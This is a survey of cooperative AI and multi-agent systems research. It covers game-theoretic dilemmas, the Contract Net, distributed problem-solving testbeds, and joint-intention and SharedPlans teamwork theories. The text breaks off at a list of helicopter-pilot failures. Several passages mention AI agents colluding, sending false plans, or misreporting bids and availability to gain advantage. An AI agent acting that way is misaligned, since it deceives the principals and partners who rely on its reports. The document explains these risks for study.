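# Cooperative AI and Multi-Agent Systems Research: Origins and Agenda

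## Agents, shared interests and the games used to describe them

Multi-agent systems research is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several agents acting in the same setting, where each agent's actions affect the results for the others. Cooperative AI is a younger field that grew partly out of it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, or how well off they are as a group. Researchers in both fields study how several artificial agents, and the people they act for, can achieve together what none of them can achieve alone. This depends a good deal on whether their interests agree, and researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for describing those interests from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's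 decisions.

### Agents and principals

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. Vlassis (2003) repeats a very broad one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A person fits that definition, and arguably so does a thermostat. Most researchers who build agents mean something narrower, and here an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions toward goals with some independence.

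Ana and Ben each have a scheduling assistant, a program that reads its user's calendar and answers their email. Ana tells hers to arrange an hour-long meeting with Ben, and the two programs exchange proposals until they settle on a time. Each program is an agent. Ana and Ben are the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act.

The two programs form a multi-agent system, which is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. *Multiagent Systems*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists the usual assumptions. Each agent decides for itself, using what it knows about its surroundings and the other agents. The outcome depends on all their actions. Each agent also has its own utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that agent. The scheduling assistants fit these assumptions well enough. Ben's program cannot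 see Ana's calendar, neither program can set a meeting alone, and an hour that suits Ana may be inconvenient for Ben.

It is not always clear who an AI agent's principal is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, describes a customer whose AI agent negotiates a price with a seller's AI agent, when the same company developed and operates both. The customer might reasonably wonder whose interests their agent serves, and policymakers would have to consider whether the two agents could collude.

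Even agents that are entirely loyal to their own principals may not cooperate with each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. For example, two loyal assistants will compete for the last free dentist appointment if both principals want it.

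### How far interests agree

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how agents' payoffs move together. A payoff is the number that an agent, or its principal, gets from an outcome.

Under pure common interest, anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'. Ana and Ben have purely common interests if they care only about meeting as soon as possible. Under pure conflict, a gain for one always comes with a loss for the other, as when the dentist has one free hour and either Ana or Ben will certainly get it. Everything in between involves mixed motives, where interests agree on some points and clash on others. For example, Ana and Ben might both want the meeting, but she prefers the morning and he prefers the afternoon.

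Agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate. One assistant may write a date as 3/4, meaning the third of April, while the other schedules the meeting for the fourth of March. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and use conflict for failures to cooperate between agents whose goals differ. The remedies are likely to differ too, since a shared date format would prevent the mix-up but wouldn't resolve a disagreement over whether to meet in the morning. Hammond and colleagues also use a third term, collusion, for settings such as markets, where agents cooperate but outsiders would prefer that they did not.

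Pure conflict, as in chess and poker, makes up a small share of possible games. In the simplest kind of game, two players have two options each, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. A taxonomy by David Robinson and David Goforth contains 144 distinct games of this kind. Dafoe and colleagues show that in the overwhelming majority of them, the players have at least some interest in common. Pure conflict is even harder to construct with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third. This count does not measure how often each kind of game occurs in real life, where Dafoe and colleagues believe, but do not show, that pure conflict is relatively rare.

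### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of mixed motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering the game. Early in 1950, while working at the RAND Corporation, they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess against each other.

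The scheduling assistants can take the place of the prisoners. Suppose they must send each other lists of their principals' free hours at the same time. An assistant cooperates if it lists every hour its principal has free, and defects if it claims that only its principal's favourite hour is free. If both cooperate, they reach a tolerable compromise. If only one defects, the meeting is held at the defector's favourite hour, which the honest side has to accept because it listed that hour as free. If both defect, their lists have no hour in common and there is no meeting.

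The payoff table shows this, with Ana's payoff first in each cell and Ben's second. The numbers come from Dafoe and colleagues, and the calendars are there only to make them easier to read.

| | Ben's assistant cooperates | Ben's assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ana's assistant defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Ben's assistant cooperates, Ana's gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Ben's assistant defects, Ana's gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting gives it half a point more either way, so it does not need to guess what Ben's will do. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning holds for Ben's assistant. Both therefore defect and get 0, when they could each have got 1 by cooperating.

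Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If only one assistant switched to honesty, its payoff would drop from 0 to −0.5. The other three cells are not equilibria, because in each at least one assistant is cooperating and would gain by defecting.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In this case, both agents gain. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that allows such a change. When only one agent defects, for instance, any move that helps the other agent hurts the defector. The game's only stable outcome is therefore also the only one that both agents would be better off leaving together. Researchers call any situation with this structure a social dilemma, because each agent's individually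 best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

Letting the assistants talk beforehand does not help much, because a promise to be honest doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and each assistant still does better by breaking it. Temptation is the only obstacle to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while other small games, such as Stag Hunt and Chicken, illustrate different obstacles.

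### When the same agents meet again

Ana and Ben will probably need more than one meeting. If their assistants play the game repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before, so an assistant that cheats in one round may do worse in later ones.

The simplest arrangement of this sort is a threat. Each assistant cooperates at first but defects forever once the other has defected. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, or GRIM. The idea is nearly as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it appears in John Nash's comments on a draft of Flood's report.

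Whether the threat works depends on how much the future counts. Let w be the weight of the next round compared with the present one, so that a payoff of 1 is worth 1 today, w in the next round, w² in the round after, and so on, with w somewhere between 0 and 1. An assistant that goes on cooperating with a grim-trigger partner collects 1 in every round. The total is

1 + w + w² + w³ + … = 1/(1 − w).

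An assistant that defects now gets 1.5 at once. After that its partner defects forever, the best it can do is defect as well, and it gets 0 in every later round. Its total is 1.5. Cooperation therefore holds if

1/(1 − w) ≥ 1.5,

which works out to w ≥ 1/3. If the next round counts at least a third as much as the present one, neither assistant gains by cheating. With w at one half, cooperation is worth 2 and cheating 1.5. With w at one quarter, cooperation is worth only about 1.33, and the threat fails. Waiting a few rounds before cheating changes nothing, because the road ahead looks the same from every round.

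One can also read w as the probability that there will be a next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes little mathematical difference. On that reading, a value of one third means that the assistants play only one and a half rounds on average, which is surprisingly few to support honesty.

That figure depends on the payoffs. Course slides from the University of Michigan do the same calculation with a profit of 60 per period for cooperating, 72 in the period of cheating, and 54 in every period after that. In this case, players must value the next period's profit at more than two thirds of the current period's for cooperation to last. Cheating brings in an extra 12 once and lowers profit by only 6 in each later period. The punishment is mild compared with the temptation, so players must be more patient for it to deter them.

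One of several catches is that the assistants must not know which round is the last. In a known last round, defecting can't harm later cooperation, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. The result holds for perfectly rational players who are certain of each other's rationality. People, however, play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

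Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. If two assistants always defect, neither gains by being honest alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how much they value the future. Repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one. How agents move from mutual defection to cooperation is a separate and harder problem.

Grim trigger also handles mistakes badly, since a single one, such as a calendar that fails to load, ends cooperation for good. A gentler alternative is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and it won a second tournament against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation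 has since declined. Several re-stagings were held in 2004 and 2005, and in the one closest to the original it came fourteenth out of fifty. Mistakes are a problem for tit-for-tat too, because one error between two players using it starts a long chain of alternating retaliation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a long game with occasional random errors, their average payoff falls toward what two players choosing by coin flip would get. With the payoffs above, that is 0.5 a round instead of 1.

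The 2020 proposal by Dafoe and colleagues makes a small error in giving tit-for-tat as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's strategy remains its best reply after any history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. Tit-for-tat does not generally meet this condition. Suppose Ana's assistant defects once by accident. If Ben's retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two fall into alternation and Ben's gets 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and so on. If it forgives the defection and keeps cooperating, it gets 1 in every round. Forgiving pays better whenever w is above one third, so a self-interested player would then rather not carry out the threat to retaliate. Grim trigger does meet the condition, since once both sides are defecting forever, neither can do better by stopping. The error does not affect the paper's broader point that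 repetition can support cooperation that a single round cannot.

### Agents that learn and agents that use language

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its strategy by acting, receiving a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusting so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It may learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, or a value function, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment. Each agent's task is harder because the others keep changing while it learns.

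A language-model agent uses a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, to make its decisions. Developers connect the model to tools such as a calendar or a web browser, to a memory, or to other agents, and turn its output into actions. Hammond and colleagues observe that because software is easy to copy, developers can spread the high cost of training one such model over millions of running instances, so these agents are likely to meet one another often.

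### Three names for the research

The study of interacting artificial agents has gone by three names, which overlap in time. Weiss (1999) used two of them in the title of one book, *Multiagent Systems: A Modern Approach to Distributed Artificial Intelligence*.

- Distributed artificial intelligence, or distributed AI, was in use as a name by 1980. Its researchers divided a task among several separate problem solvers, and commonly assumed that these were benevolent and would help one another whenever asked.
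- Multi-agent systems became the usual name during the 1990s. Researchers turned to markets, auctions and negotiation, where agents may serve different principals and look after their own interests.
- Cooperative AI dates from 2020. Dafoe and colleagues wanted research on common interest to continue, but asked for more work on mixed motives, where agents have something to gain from each other and also some reason for distrust.

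## Machines that divide a problem among themselves, 1970s and 1980s

Until the late 1970s, most AI researchers wrote problem-solving programs for a single processor. By then processors were getting cheaper and engineers had begun to link computers into networks. Randall Davis of MIT and Reid Smith of a Canadian defence laboratory saw these changes as a chance to have several machines work on one problem, in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (1981). Many of the early projects had military uses, such as tracking ships, aircraft and vehicles.

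### Why divide a problem

Some problems involve data that starts out spread across many places. Suppose microphones cover a large area and the task is to map the vehicles moving through it. Each microphone picks up only the vehicles near it, and together they may produce more data than one computer can receive and process. It makes sense to put a computer near each group of microphones to interpret the local sounds, so that it needs to send only its conclusions.

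The main constraint was bandwidth, the amount of data a channel can carry in a given time. Davis and Smith pointed out that machines could produce data faster than they could send it over any distance, and expected the gap to widen. They therefore wanted each machine to spend most of its time computing and little communicating, an arrangement they called loose coupling. Loose coupling rules out very small jobs, since sending a simple sum to another machine takes more work than calculating it.

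They also hoped for reliability, because a network with no central machine can keep working, though more slowly, after a part fails. They suggested, without testing the idea, that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might be easier than building one machine twenty times as large, or even ten times.

The drawback is that each machine has information about only part of the problem, so it may repeat another machine's work, undo it, or tie up a resource that another machine needs. Giving every machine complete information would prevent this, but it would use far too much bandwidth. Researchers had to find a way to get sensible overall behaviour from many decisions, each based on partial information. Davis and Smith called this the problem of coherence.

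### The workshop at Endicott House

*Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) describes the first meeting on the subject. Twenty-two people met at Endicott House from June 9 to 11, 1980, and did not entirely agree on what distributed AI was. Their projects included air traffic control, factory scheduling, naval command and a model of vision in the brain.

Davis's summary nevertheless defines distributed AI as the use of several distinct problem solvers, each in its own system, on problems that seem unsuited to a single problem solver, machine or place of computation. Researchers had long recognised the need to distribute data, but the participants also wanted to distribute control, so that no one machine would direct all the others.

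Nils Nilsson of SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote the report's opening argument. People often asked him why anyone would try to build several cooperating intelligences before managing to build one. He replied that the work might help with building one, and might even be necessary for it. A very knowledgeable system may run efficiently only if its designers divide it into loosely coupled parts. A program that can reason about what another program believes and plans may also teach researchers how a program could reason about itself or its human user. Existing planning programs mostly assumed that nothing in the world changed except through their own actions, and researchers would have to drop that assumption in a world with other agents. Nilsson had few results yet. He and his colleague Kurt Konolige had tried their planning method only on paper, with small problems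 about toy blocks.

Davis also distinguished the new field from distributed processing, the better-known practice of linking computers that do different jobs, such as handling a company's payroll, its orders and its factory equipment. Each job has its own requirements, so the network's designers must consider access and protection, and they treat cooperation as a compromise between systems that may be incompatible. In distributed AI, the whole network had one task and the machines had no other duties. Davis therefore assumed the machines were "perfectly willing to accommodate one another" and asked how they could work as an effective team.

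By making this benevolence assumption, the researchers limited their study to agents with purely common interests. Jeff Barnett of the University of Southern California did the same for his sensor network. He wrote that because all its parts shared a goal, they should allocate resources for the good of the whole system rather than compete for them in the usual sense.

### The Contract Net

The best-known method from this work is the Contract Net, a set of message types and rules that machines use to assign jobs to one another. The name goes back to a one-page conference paper, Smith (1977), *The Contract Net*. Smith (1980), *The Contract Net Protocol*, gives the full rules.

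A node (a machine in the network) becomes a manager when it has a job to hand out. It broadcasts a task announcement, which briefly describes the job, states what a node must have to do it, lists the information a bid should contain, and sets a deadline. In one of Smith's simulations, node 25 had plenty of processing power but no sensors. It announced that it needed signal data, limited the job to nodes with sensors in a certain area, and requested each bidder's position and sensor list.

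Nodes that meet the requirements rank the announcement against others they have received. When a node is free, it can bid for the job it ranks highest. The sensor nodes in the simulation ranked managers by distance, because a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. In its bid to node 25, node 42 sent its position and the details of three sensors.

The manager compares the bids and sends an award to the best bidder, or to several, and each winner becomes a contractor. Node 25 chose contractors that would cover its area with a good mix of sensors, and it awarded node 42 a contract for data from two of node 42's three sensors. The manager and the bidders used different criteria, and a contract formed only where each had selected the other. Smith calls this process negotiation, although it doesn't include counter-offers.

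When the contractor finishes, it reports the result to the manager. If the job is too large, the contractor can divide it and announce the parts. It then manages those smaller contracts while remaining a contractor for the original one, and its own contractors can do the same. A hierarchy forms as the work requires, without any node in charge of the whole network. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the job again.

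### Three nodes and a bad bargain

An invented example shows how the Contract Net works and how it can go wrong. Node 1 has a recording of traffic noise and needs another node to identify the vehicles in it. It announces the job and requests time estimates. Node 2 bids six minutes and node 3 bids four, so node 1 awards the job to node 3.

A minute later, node 1 has another job to hand out, which takes five minutes and needs special hardware that only node 3 has. Node 3 is busy until minute 4, so it finishes the new job at minute 9. If the slower node had taken the recording, everything would have been ready three minutes earlier.

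| Who gets the recording | Recording finished | Later job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Node 3, the faster bidder | minute 4 | minute 9 |
| Node 2, the slower bidder | minute 6 | minute 6 |

Both bids were honest, and node 1 made the best choice it could with the information it had, which did not include the later job. Keeping node 3 free for that job would have been better.

Decisions made at the same time can also clash. Davis and Smith imagine two managers, A and B, each with one job to assign, and two nodes, X and Y, that bid on both jobs. The managers score the bids from 0 to 1.

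| | Bid from X | Bid from Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Manager B** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers choose X. Smith's rules make bids binding, so X must do both jobs in turn while Y gets neither. If each bidder gets one job, assigning X to A and Y to B gives a total score of 1.1, while the opposite assignment gives 1.6. (Adding the scores assumes that both managers use the same scale.) Neither manager can tell which assignment is better, because neither knows the other's scores.

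This conflict only loosely resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Davis and Smith compare it in a footnote. Mutual cooperation in that game benefits both players, whereas here the better assignment lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.6. The obstacle is also different, because A lacks information about B's scores and isn't tempted to keep X at B's expense. A benevolent manager would accept Y if it had those scores.

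Managers could exchange their scores before every award, but this would use up bandwidth. Davis and Smith accepted imperfect matching instead, and reported that it did not seriously harm overall performance in a small set of simulated experiments. For their main example, a sensor network that maps traffic, they said they had chosen assumptions to show off the protocol's features, and they assumed that the low-level signal-processing software was available. The simulations show that the Contract Net can organise a network, but not how it would compare with a good central scheduler.

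An announcement may bring no bids because all the suitable nodes are busy, because they ranked the job too low, or because no node can do it. Waiting helps in the first two cases, but in the last the manager has to loosen its requirements. Smith therefore added special replies that nodes can send to show the manager which case it is in. He also let a node that becomes free advertise itself and wait for a manager to send it work, for times when the network is so busy that most announcements go unanswered.

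### Sharing unfinished results

The Contract Net works best when a node can do its job mostly alone. In a discussion at the 1980 workshop, Davis described problems that are harder to divide. Sometimes a part makes no sense in isolation. In a line drawing of a pile of blocks, for instance, one corner can be read in several ways until one looks at the corners next to it. In other problems each part has a solution, but the solutions conflict. If separate teams plan the rooms, wiring and plumbing for a building renovation, their plans may clash so badly that they cannot be reconciled later. In both cases the problem solvers have to exchange information while they work.

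Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s, combined several specialist programs. Speech is ambiguous, and none of the programs could resolve much of the ambiguity alone, so each posted its guesses in a shared memory, called a blackboard, where the others could build on them.

Victor Lesser and Lee Erman then experimented with spreading this kind of interpretation over several machines, and reported the results in 1979. For example, one machine might have the first half of a spoken sentence and be unable to tell whether that half ends in "for" or "four". If the machine with the second half has recognised "o'clock" at the start, it can settle the question by sending that word. According to Davis, who cites the experiment, processors usually make very limited progress when each works on its own segment in isolation, and letting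 them share guesses along the way is far more effective.

Lesser moved to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, where he and Daniel Corkill developed the idea into what they called functionally accurate, cooperative systems. A system is functionally accurate if it eventually reaches the right answer, even though some of its machines produce wrong or contradictory intermediate results. Designers of conventional parallel systems tried to keep every machine's information consistent at all times, which takes many messages. Lesser and Corkill had their nodes exchange tentative results and resolve contradictions as they combined them. If a message was late, the node continued with the data it had. Lesser conjectured at the workshop that the distributed version of Hearsay-II had worked because it could reach the correct interpretation by more than one route.

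### The vehicle-monitoring testbed

*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) presents a simulator for finding out when such a network would work well. Each simulated node received sensor data from part of an area and worked out which vehicles were moving through it. The nodes then had to combine their local maps into one. Researchers could vary the arrangement of the nodes, the quality of the communication channels, the errors in the sensor data and the sophistication of the nodes' knowledge, and then measure the network's progress.

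Experiments in the testbed typically compared ways of coordinating the same network under different conditions. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, Durfee and Rosenschein's 1994 comparison of the two research traditions, reports that researchers usually judged a run by response time, or how long the network took to produce a correct account of the vehicles' movements. A good method of coordination kept this time low even when the experimenters added noise to the data, dropped messages or disabled some nodes.

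Sharing results turned out to have drawbacks as well as benefits. Durfee and Rosenschein report that without clear guidelines about who was responsible for what, nodes could distract one another and flood one another with superfluous information. For example, a node with a noisy sensor might detect a vehicle that isn't there and send its path to a neighbour. Although the message is meant to help, it slows the network because the neighbour spends time searching for that vehicle instead of following a real one.

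One remedy was to give the network an organisation. Corkill and Lesser's *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* describes nodes that follow a high-level plan for cooperation but decide for themselves what to do next. For example, the plan might make one node responsible for the northern half of an area but let it choose the order in which it examines the signals there. A fixed plan can become outdated, so Lesser and Corkill also wanted networks to reorganise themselves. The network would have to detect that its organisation was working less well, propose alternatives, weigh the drawbacks of changing against those of carrying on, and change if it was worthwhile. This was still a research goal at the time of the 1980 workshop.

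Edmund Durfee and Lesser later developed partial global planning, in which nodes exchange their plans as well as their results. Each node plans its own work and learns about the plans of some of the others. It combines these with its own plan into a partial global plan, a picture of what that group of nodes is doing together. If two nodes both intend to analyse a strip of land that their sensors share, one can leave it to the other. Plans change as new data arrive, so the nodes keep revising their picture of the group. In *Coordination in Distributed Problem-Solving Networks*, a progress report covering part of 1989, Lesser wrote that his group was extending the method and had modified the testbed to study coordination in real time.

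Partial global planning depends on benevolence too. A node changes its plan assuming that the others will change theirs in compatible ways. Durfee and Rosenschein note that the researchers asked how efficient the method was and how well it withstood failures and delayed messages. The researchers did not ask what would happen if a node sent a false plan to get its neighbours to do more of the work.

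### What benevolence made easy and what it left out

Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, define their field as the study of how loosely coupled problem solvers can work together on problems that are beyond any one of them. The definition explains why the nodes need each other, but not why any particular node would agree to help. Researchers could assume that nodes were benevolent. Looking back, Durfee and Rosenschein described this as assuming that agents would communicate truthfully, follow the agreed protocol, accept tasks they were able to do and carry them out as promised. Nodes in the Contract Net, for example, need no payment or persuasion to take on tasks.

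This let researchers concentrate on bandwidth, timing, noise and breakdowns, which were already difficult problems. In the examples of the three nodes and the distracting message, agents get in each other's way even though they are trying to help.

The assumption was reasonable when one team designed all the machines for one purpose, but it is much less reasonable when the machines have different owners. Suppose that nodes 2 and 3 belong to rival companies that earn a fee for each job. The owner of node 2 could program it to bid three minutes instead of six. Node 2 would then win the recording, and node 1 would detect the delay only after the award. If jobs brought no fee and only used up computing time, the owner might instead program node 2 to report falsely that it was busy. The Contract Net has no payments or penalties that would make honesty in the owners' interest. From the mid-1980s,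 Jeffrey Rosenschein and others dropped the benevolence assumption and began to study self-interested agents.

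## Joint intentions and teamwork, 1987 to 1997

The problem-solving agents of the 1980s helped one another because their designers had built them to. Around 1990, several researchers tried to define the obligations team members have to one another, especially when an agent that has agreed to help may stop. They started from philosophical work on what it means for one person to intend something.

### Intention as a commitment

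In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment to a course of action, not just a mixture of beliefs and desires, and that people need such commitments because they have little time to think. For example, Ben may want both to swim and to see a film on Saturday. Once he intends to swim, he stops comparing the two. He works out how to reach the pool, turns down plans that clash with swimming, and looks for another route if he misses the bus.

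Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formalized commitment in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and will keep wanting to until it believes that it has succeeded or never will. If the agent has a reason for the goal, it may also drop the goal when that reason disappears. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing it knowingly, so doing it by accident doesn't fulfill the intention. Cohen and Levesque also wanted to distinguish what an agent intends from what it only expects. Someone having a tooth filled may expect pain without intending it, and so won't try to bring it about if the filling doesn't hurt.

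Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, working in Australia, published another logic in 1991. It treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff used their logic to compare how firmly agents keep their intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, a single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent drops it when it no longer has the goal.

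Programmers built the same three attitudes into the belief-desire-intention architecture. An agent with this architecture stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. It repeatedly takes in new information, chooses a plan, carries out the next step, and discards plans that are finished or can no longer succeed. This lets the agent respond to new information without replanning from scratch.

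### Two drivers in convoy

These theories describe one agent at a time. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked what changes when a group acts together. Drivers who agree to travel in convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and road signs coordinate them.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses an example like this one to show that acting together takes more than each person intending to do their part as long as the other does, and each knowing this about the other. Suppose Ana is driving ahead of Ben to lead him until he knows his way home, and both have these intentions and this knowledge. Ana may realise that she has forgotten where Ben lives. She then has to give up the goal of leading him there, and nothing in their agreement stops her from speeding away. Or Ben may recognise a street and pull over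 to enjoy the scenery, while Ana wonders what has happened to him.

The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that they could. If Ana takes an odd turn, Ben may conclude that she is lost and make other plans. If Ben stops because of engine trouble, Ana may conclude that he knows the way and drive on. She might be willing to stop for him, but Ben doesn't know that, so he is afraid to pull over.

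### The joint persistent goal

One might try to fix this by treating the pair as a single agent with a persistent goal and replacing belief with mutual belief. Two people mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes the other believes it, each believes the other believes that they believe it, and so on without end. Ana and Ben would then keep their goal until they mutually believed that they had achieved it or never could.

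Levesque and colleagues credit Henry Kautz with noticing the flaw. If Ana alone discovers that the goal is impossible, she must drop it at once, although she and the other driver do not yet mutually believe this. The definition forbids her to do so, so it can only apply to pairs who never make private discoveries. Letting both drop the goal as soon as they stop mutually believing it achievable would be no better, because any doubt about the other driver would then end the agreement.

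Levesque and colleagues therefore weakened what each member can expect of the other. In their definition, Ana and Ben have a joint persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if all of the following are true:

- They mutually believe that p is currently false.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true at some point.
- Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has p as a weak goal.

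Ana has p as a weak goal if she is in one of three states:

- She does not believe that p is true, and wants it to become true.
- She believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe it.
- She believes that p will never be true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe that.

Ben can therefore rely on Ana either to be working on the goal or to be trying to tell him why she has stopped.

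Agents have a joint intention when they have a joint persistent goal of having carried out an action together, while mutually believing throughout that they are doing so. The need to maintain this mutual belief explains why people say "ready" before lifting a piano together and "uh-huh" during a long explanation. Levesque and colleagues also use the theory to explain why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, because a party that has finished the work must be able to show the other that it has.

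### When one member learns that the goal is impossible

Suppose again that Ana realises she doesn't know where Ben lives. She can no longer have the goal of leading him home, because in this logic an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs. The joint commitment requires both drivers to have the goal, so it ends at that moment.

Ana must still keep the goal as a weak goal, however, until she and Ben mutually believe that it is impossible. Since she already believes this herself, keeping the weak goal means wanting them to mutually believe it. That becomes a persistent goal, which she can't drop by driving away. She will usually have to communicate, perhaps by pulling over and explaining.

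Ben, meanwhile, keeps following her. Even if he suspects that Ana is lost, or that she is about to tell him so, he is still committed, because only a belief about the goal itself would release him. Once Ana has told him and both know that he has understood, neither has any further obligation to the other.

Levesque and colleagues defend Ben's choice to keep going, even though it may seem foolish. They argue that he can count on Ana to tell him if he is wasting his time, and that no convoy would survive if each driver quit at the first doubt. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

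The comparison is limited because a joint persistent goal, like a promise, doesn't change the payoffs of that game. The definition describes what two committed agents do, but doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to commit. Levesque and colleagues also accept that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. They call building trust between potential adversaries perhaps the most delicate part of multi-agent interaction, and their theory offers no way to detect deception.

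### SharedPlans

Grosz and Sidner approached teamwork through the study of conversation. In *Plans for Discourse*, they wanted to explain how two people can build a plan by talking, without assuming any attitude that belongs to the pair rather than to its members. The first version of their account, called SharedPlans, was among the accounts that Levesque and colleagues criticised using the convoy example. It also covered only activities that break down directly into actions by single agents. Grosz and Kraus (1993), in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*, extended it to actions by groups and to work that a group contracts out.

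The later theory adds an attitude called "intending that". An agent intends to do its own actions, but it can also intend that something be the case, including that a partner succeed. For example, Ana intends to drive and also intends that Ben be able to follow her, so she does not race through a traffic light just before it turns red.

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe summarises the conditions for a full SharedPlan. The members mutually believe that each of them intends the group to do the task, and they agree on a recipe, or set of steps. For every step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan. The other members believe that those responsible have a way to do the step, and they intend for them to succeed, but they don't need to know the details. If Ben is cooking the main course of a shared dinner, Ana has to believe that he can do it, but she doesn't need to know his recipe.

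Groups seldom have all of this, so most SharedPlans are partial. The steps may be incomplete, a job may be unclaimed, or the members may not yet share the beliefs they need. Because the members intend that the task succeed, they have a reason to fill the gaps. One of them might volunteer for the unclaimed job or persuade someone else to do it.

Tambe compares the two theories using a case where one member privately learns that the team has finished a step. Suppose a scout helicopter has checked an area while the rest of its company waits behind a hill. Under joint intentions, the scout must make the result mutually known simply because the team's current action has ended. Under SharedPlans, the scout tells the others because it intends that the company advance next and reasons that the company cannot do so until everyone knows the scouting is finished.

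With joint intentions, a scout needs less reasoning to conclude that it should report the end of a step. But this duty does not cover the enemy's location, which the other helicopters also need. A scout using SharedPlans can work out that the coordinates would help its partners choose good positions. The theories also suit different stages of teamwork, since joint intentions theory covers more about when members may stop, and SharedPlans covers more about how they divide a complicated job and deal with the parts nobody has taken.

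### Joint responsibility in a power network

Nick Jennings, a computer scientist in London, tried these ideas on industrial problems. His paper *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* describes GRATE, a general framework for cooperation that he applied to managing an electricity network and to diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator's control system. In both cases the designer built a working system fairly quickly, without adding to GRATE's built-in knowledge of how to cooperate.

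Jennings found that a shared goal was not enough, because agents could pursue it by methods that cancelled each other out. He therefore added a commitment to a common plan and called the combination joint responsibility. *On Being Responsible* sets out what must be true before joint work begins and how members should behave once it has. If the goal becomes pointless, the team can stop, but if only the plan has failed, the members still share the goal and can look for another plan.

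The electricity system, GRATE*, put this into practice. An organiser agent noticed the need for joint action, recruited a team and made sure its members were committed. *Specification and Implementation of a Belief-Desire-Joint-Intention Architecture for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Jennings, 1993) describes the design, which adds joint intentions to the usual beliefs, desires and intentions. *Using Joint Responsibility to Coordinate Collaborative Problem Solving in Dynamic Environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1992) compares joint responsibility with selfish problem solvers and with groups in which cooperation emerged from the agents' interactions. The comparison was made in changing conditions, where agents had only a partial and imprecise view of the network. The tests concerned a real industrial problem, but according to Tambe, GRATE* appears to have concentrated on a team of three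 agents, which leaves open how well the method would work in larger teams.

### STEAM and the helicopter pilots

Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, came to the theories after a run of practical failures. His group wrote software pilots for a military training simulator, in which companies of up to eight attack helicopters flew missions. At first each pilot had specific instructions for coordinating with the others, such as telling those waiting behind when an area had been scouted. This worked with two or three pilots. With more pilots and harder missions, it went wrong in ways nobody had expected:

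- A commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, abandoning its company.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders early and left while its teammates were still at the base.
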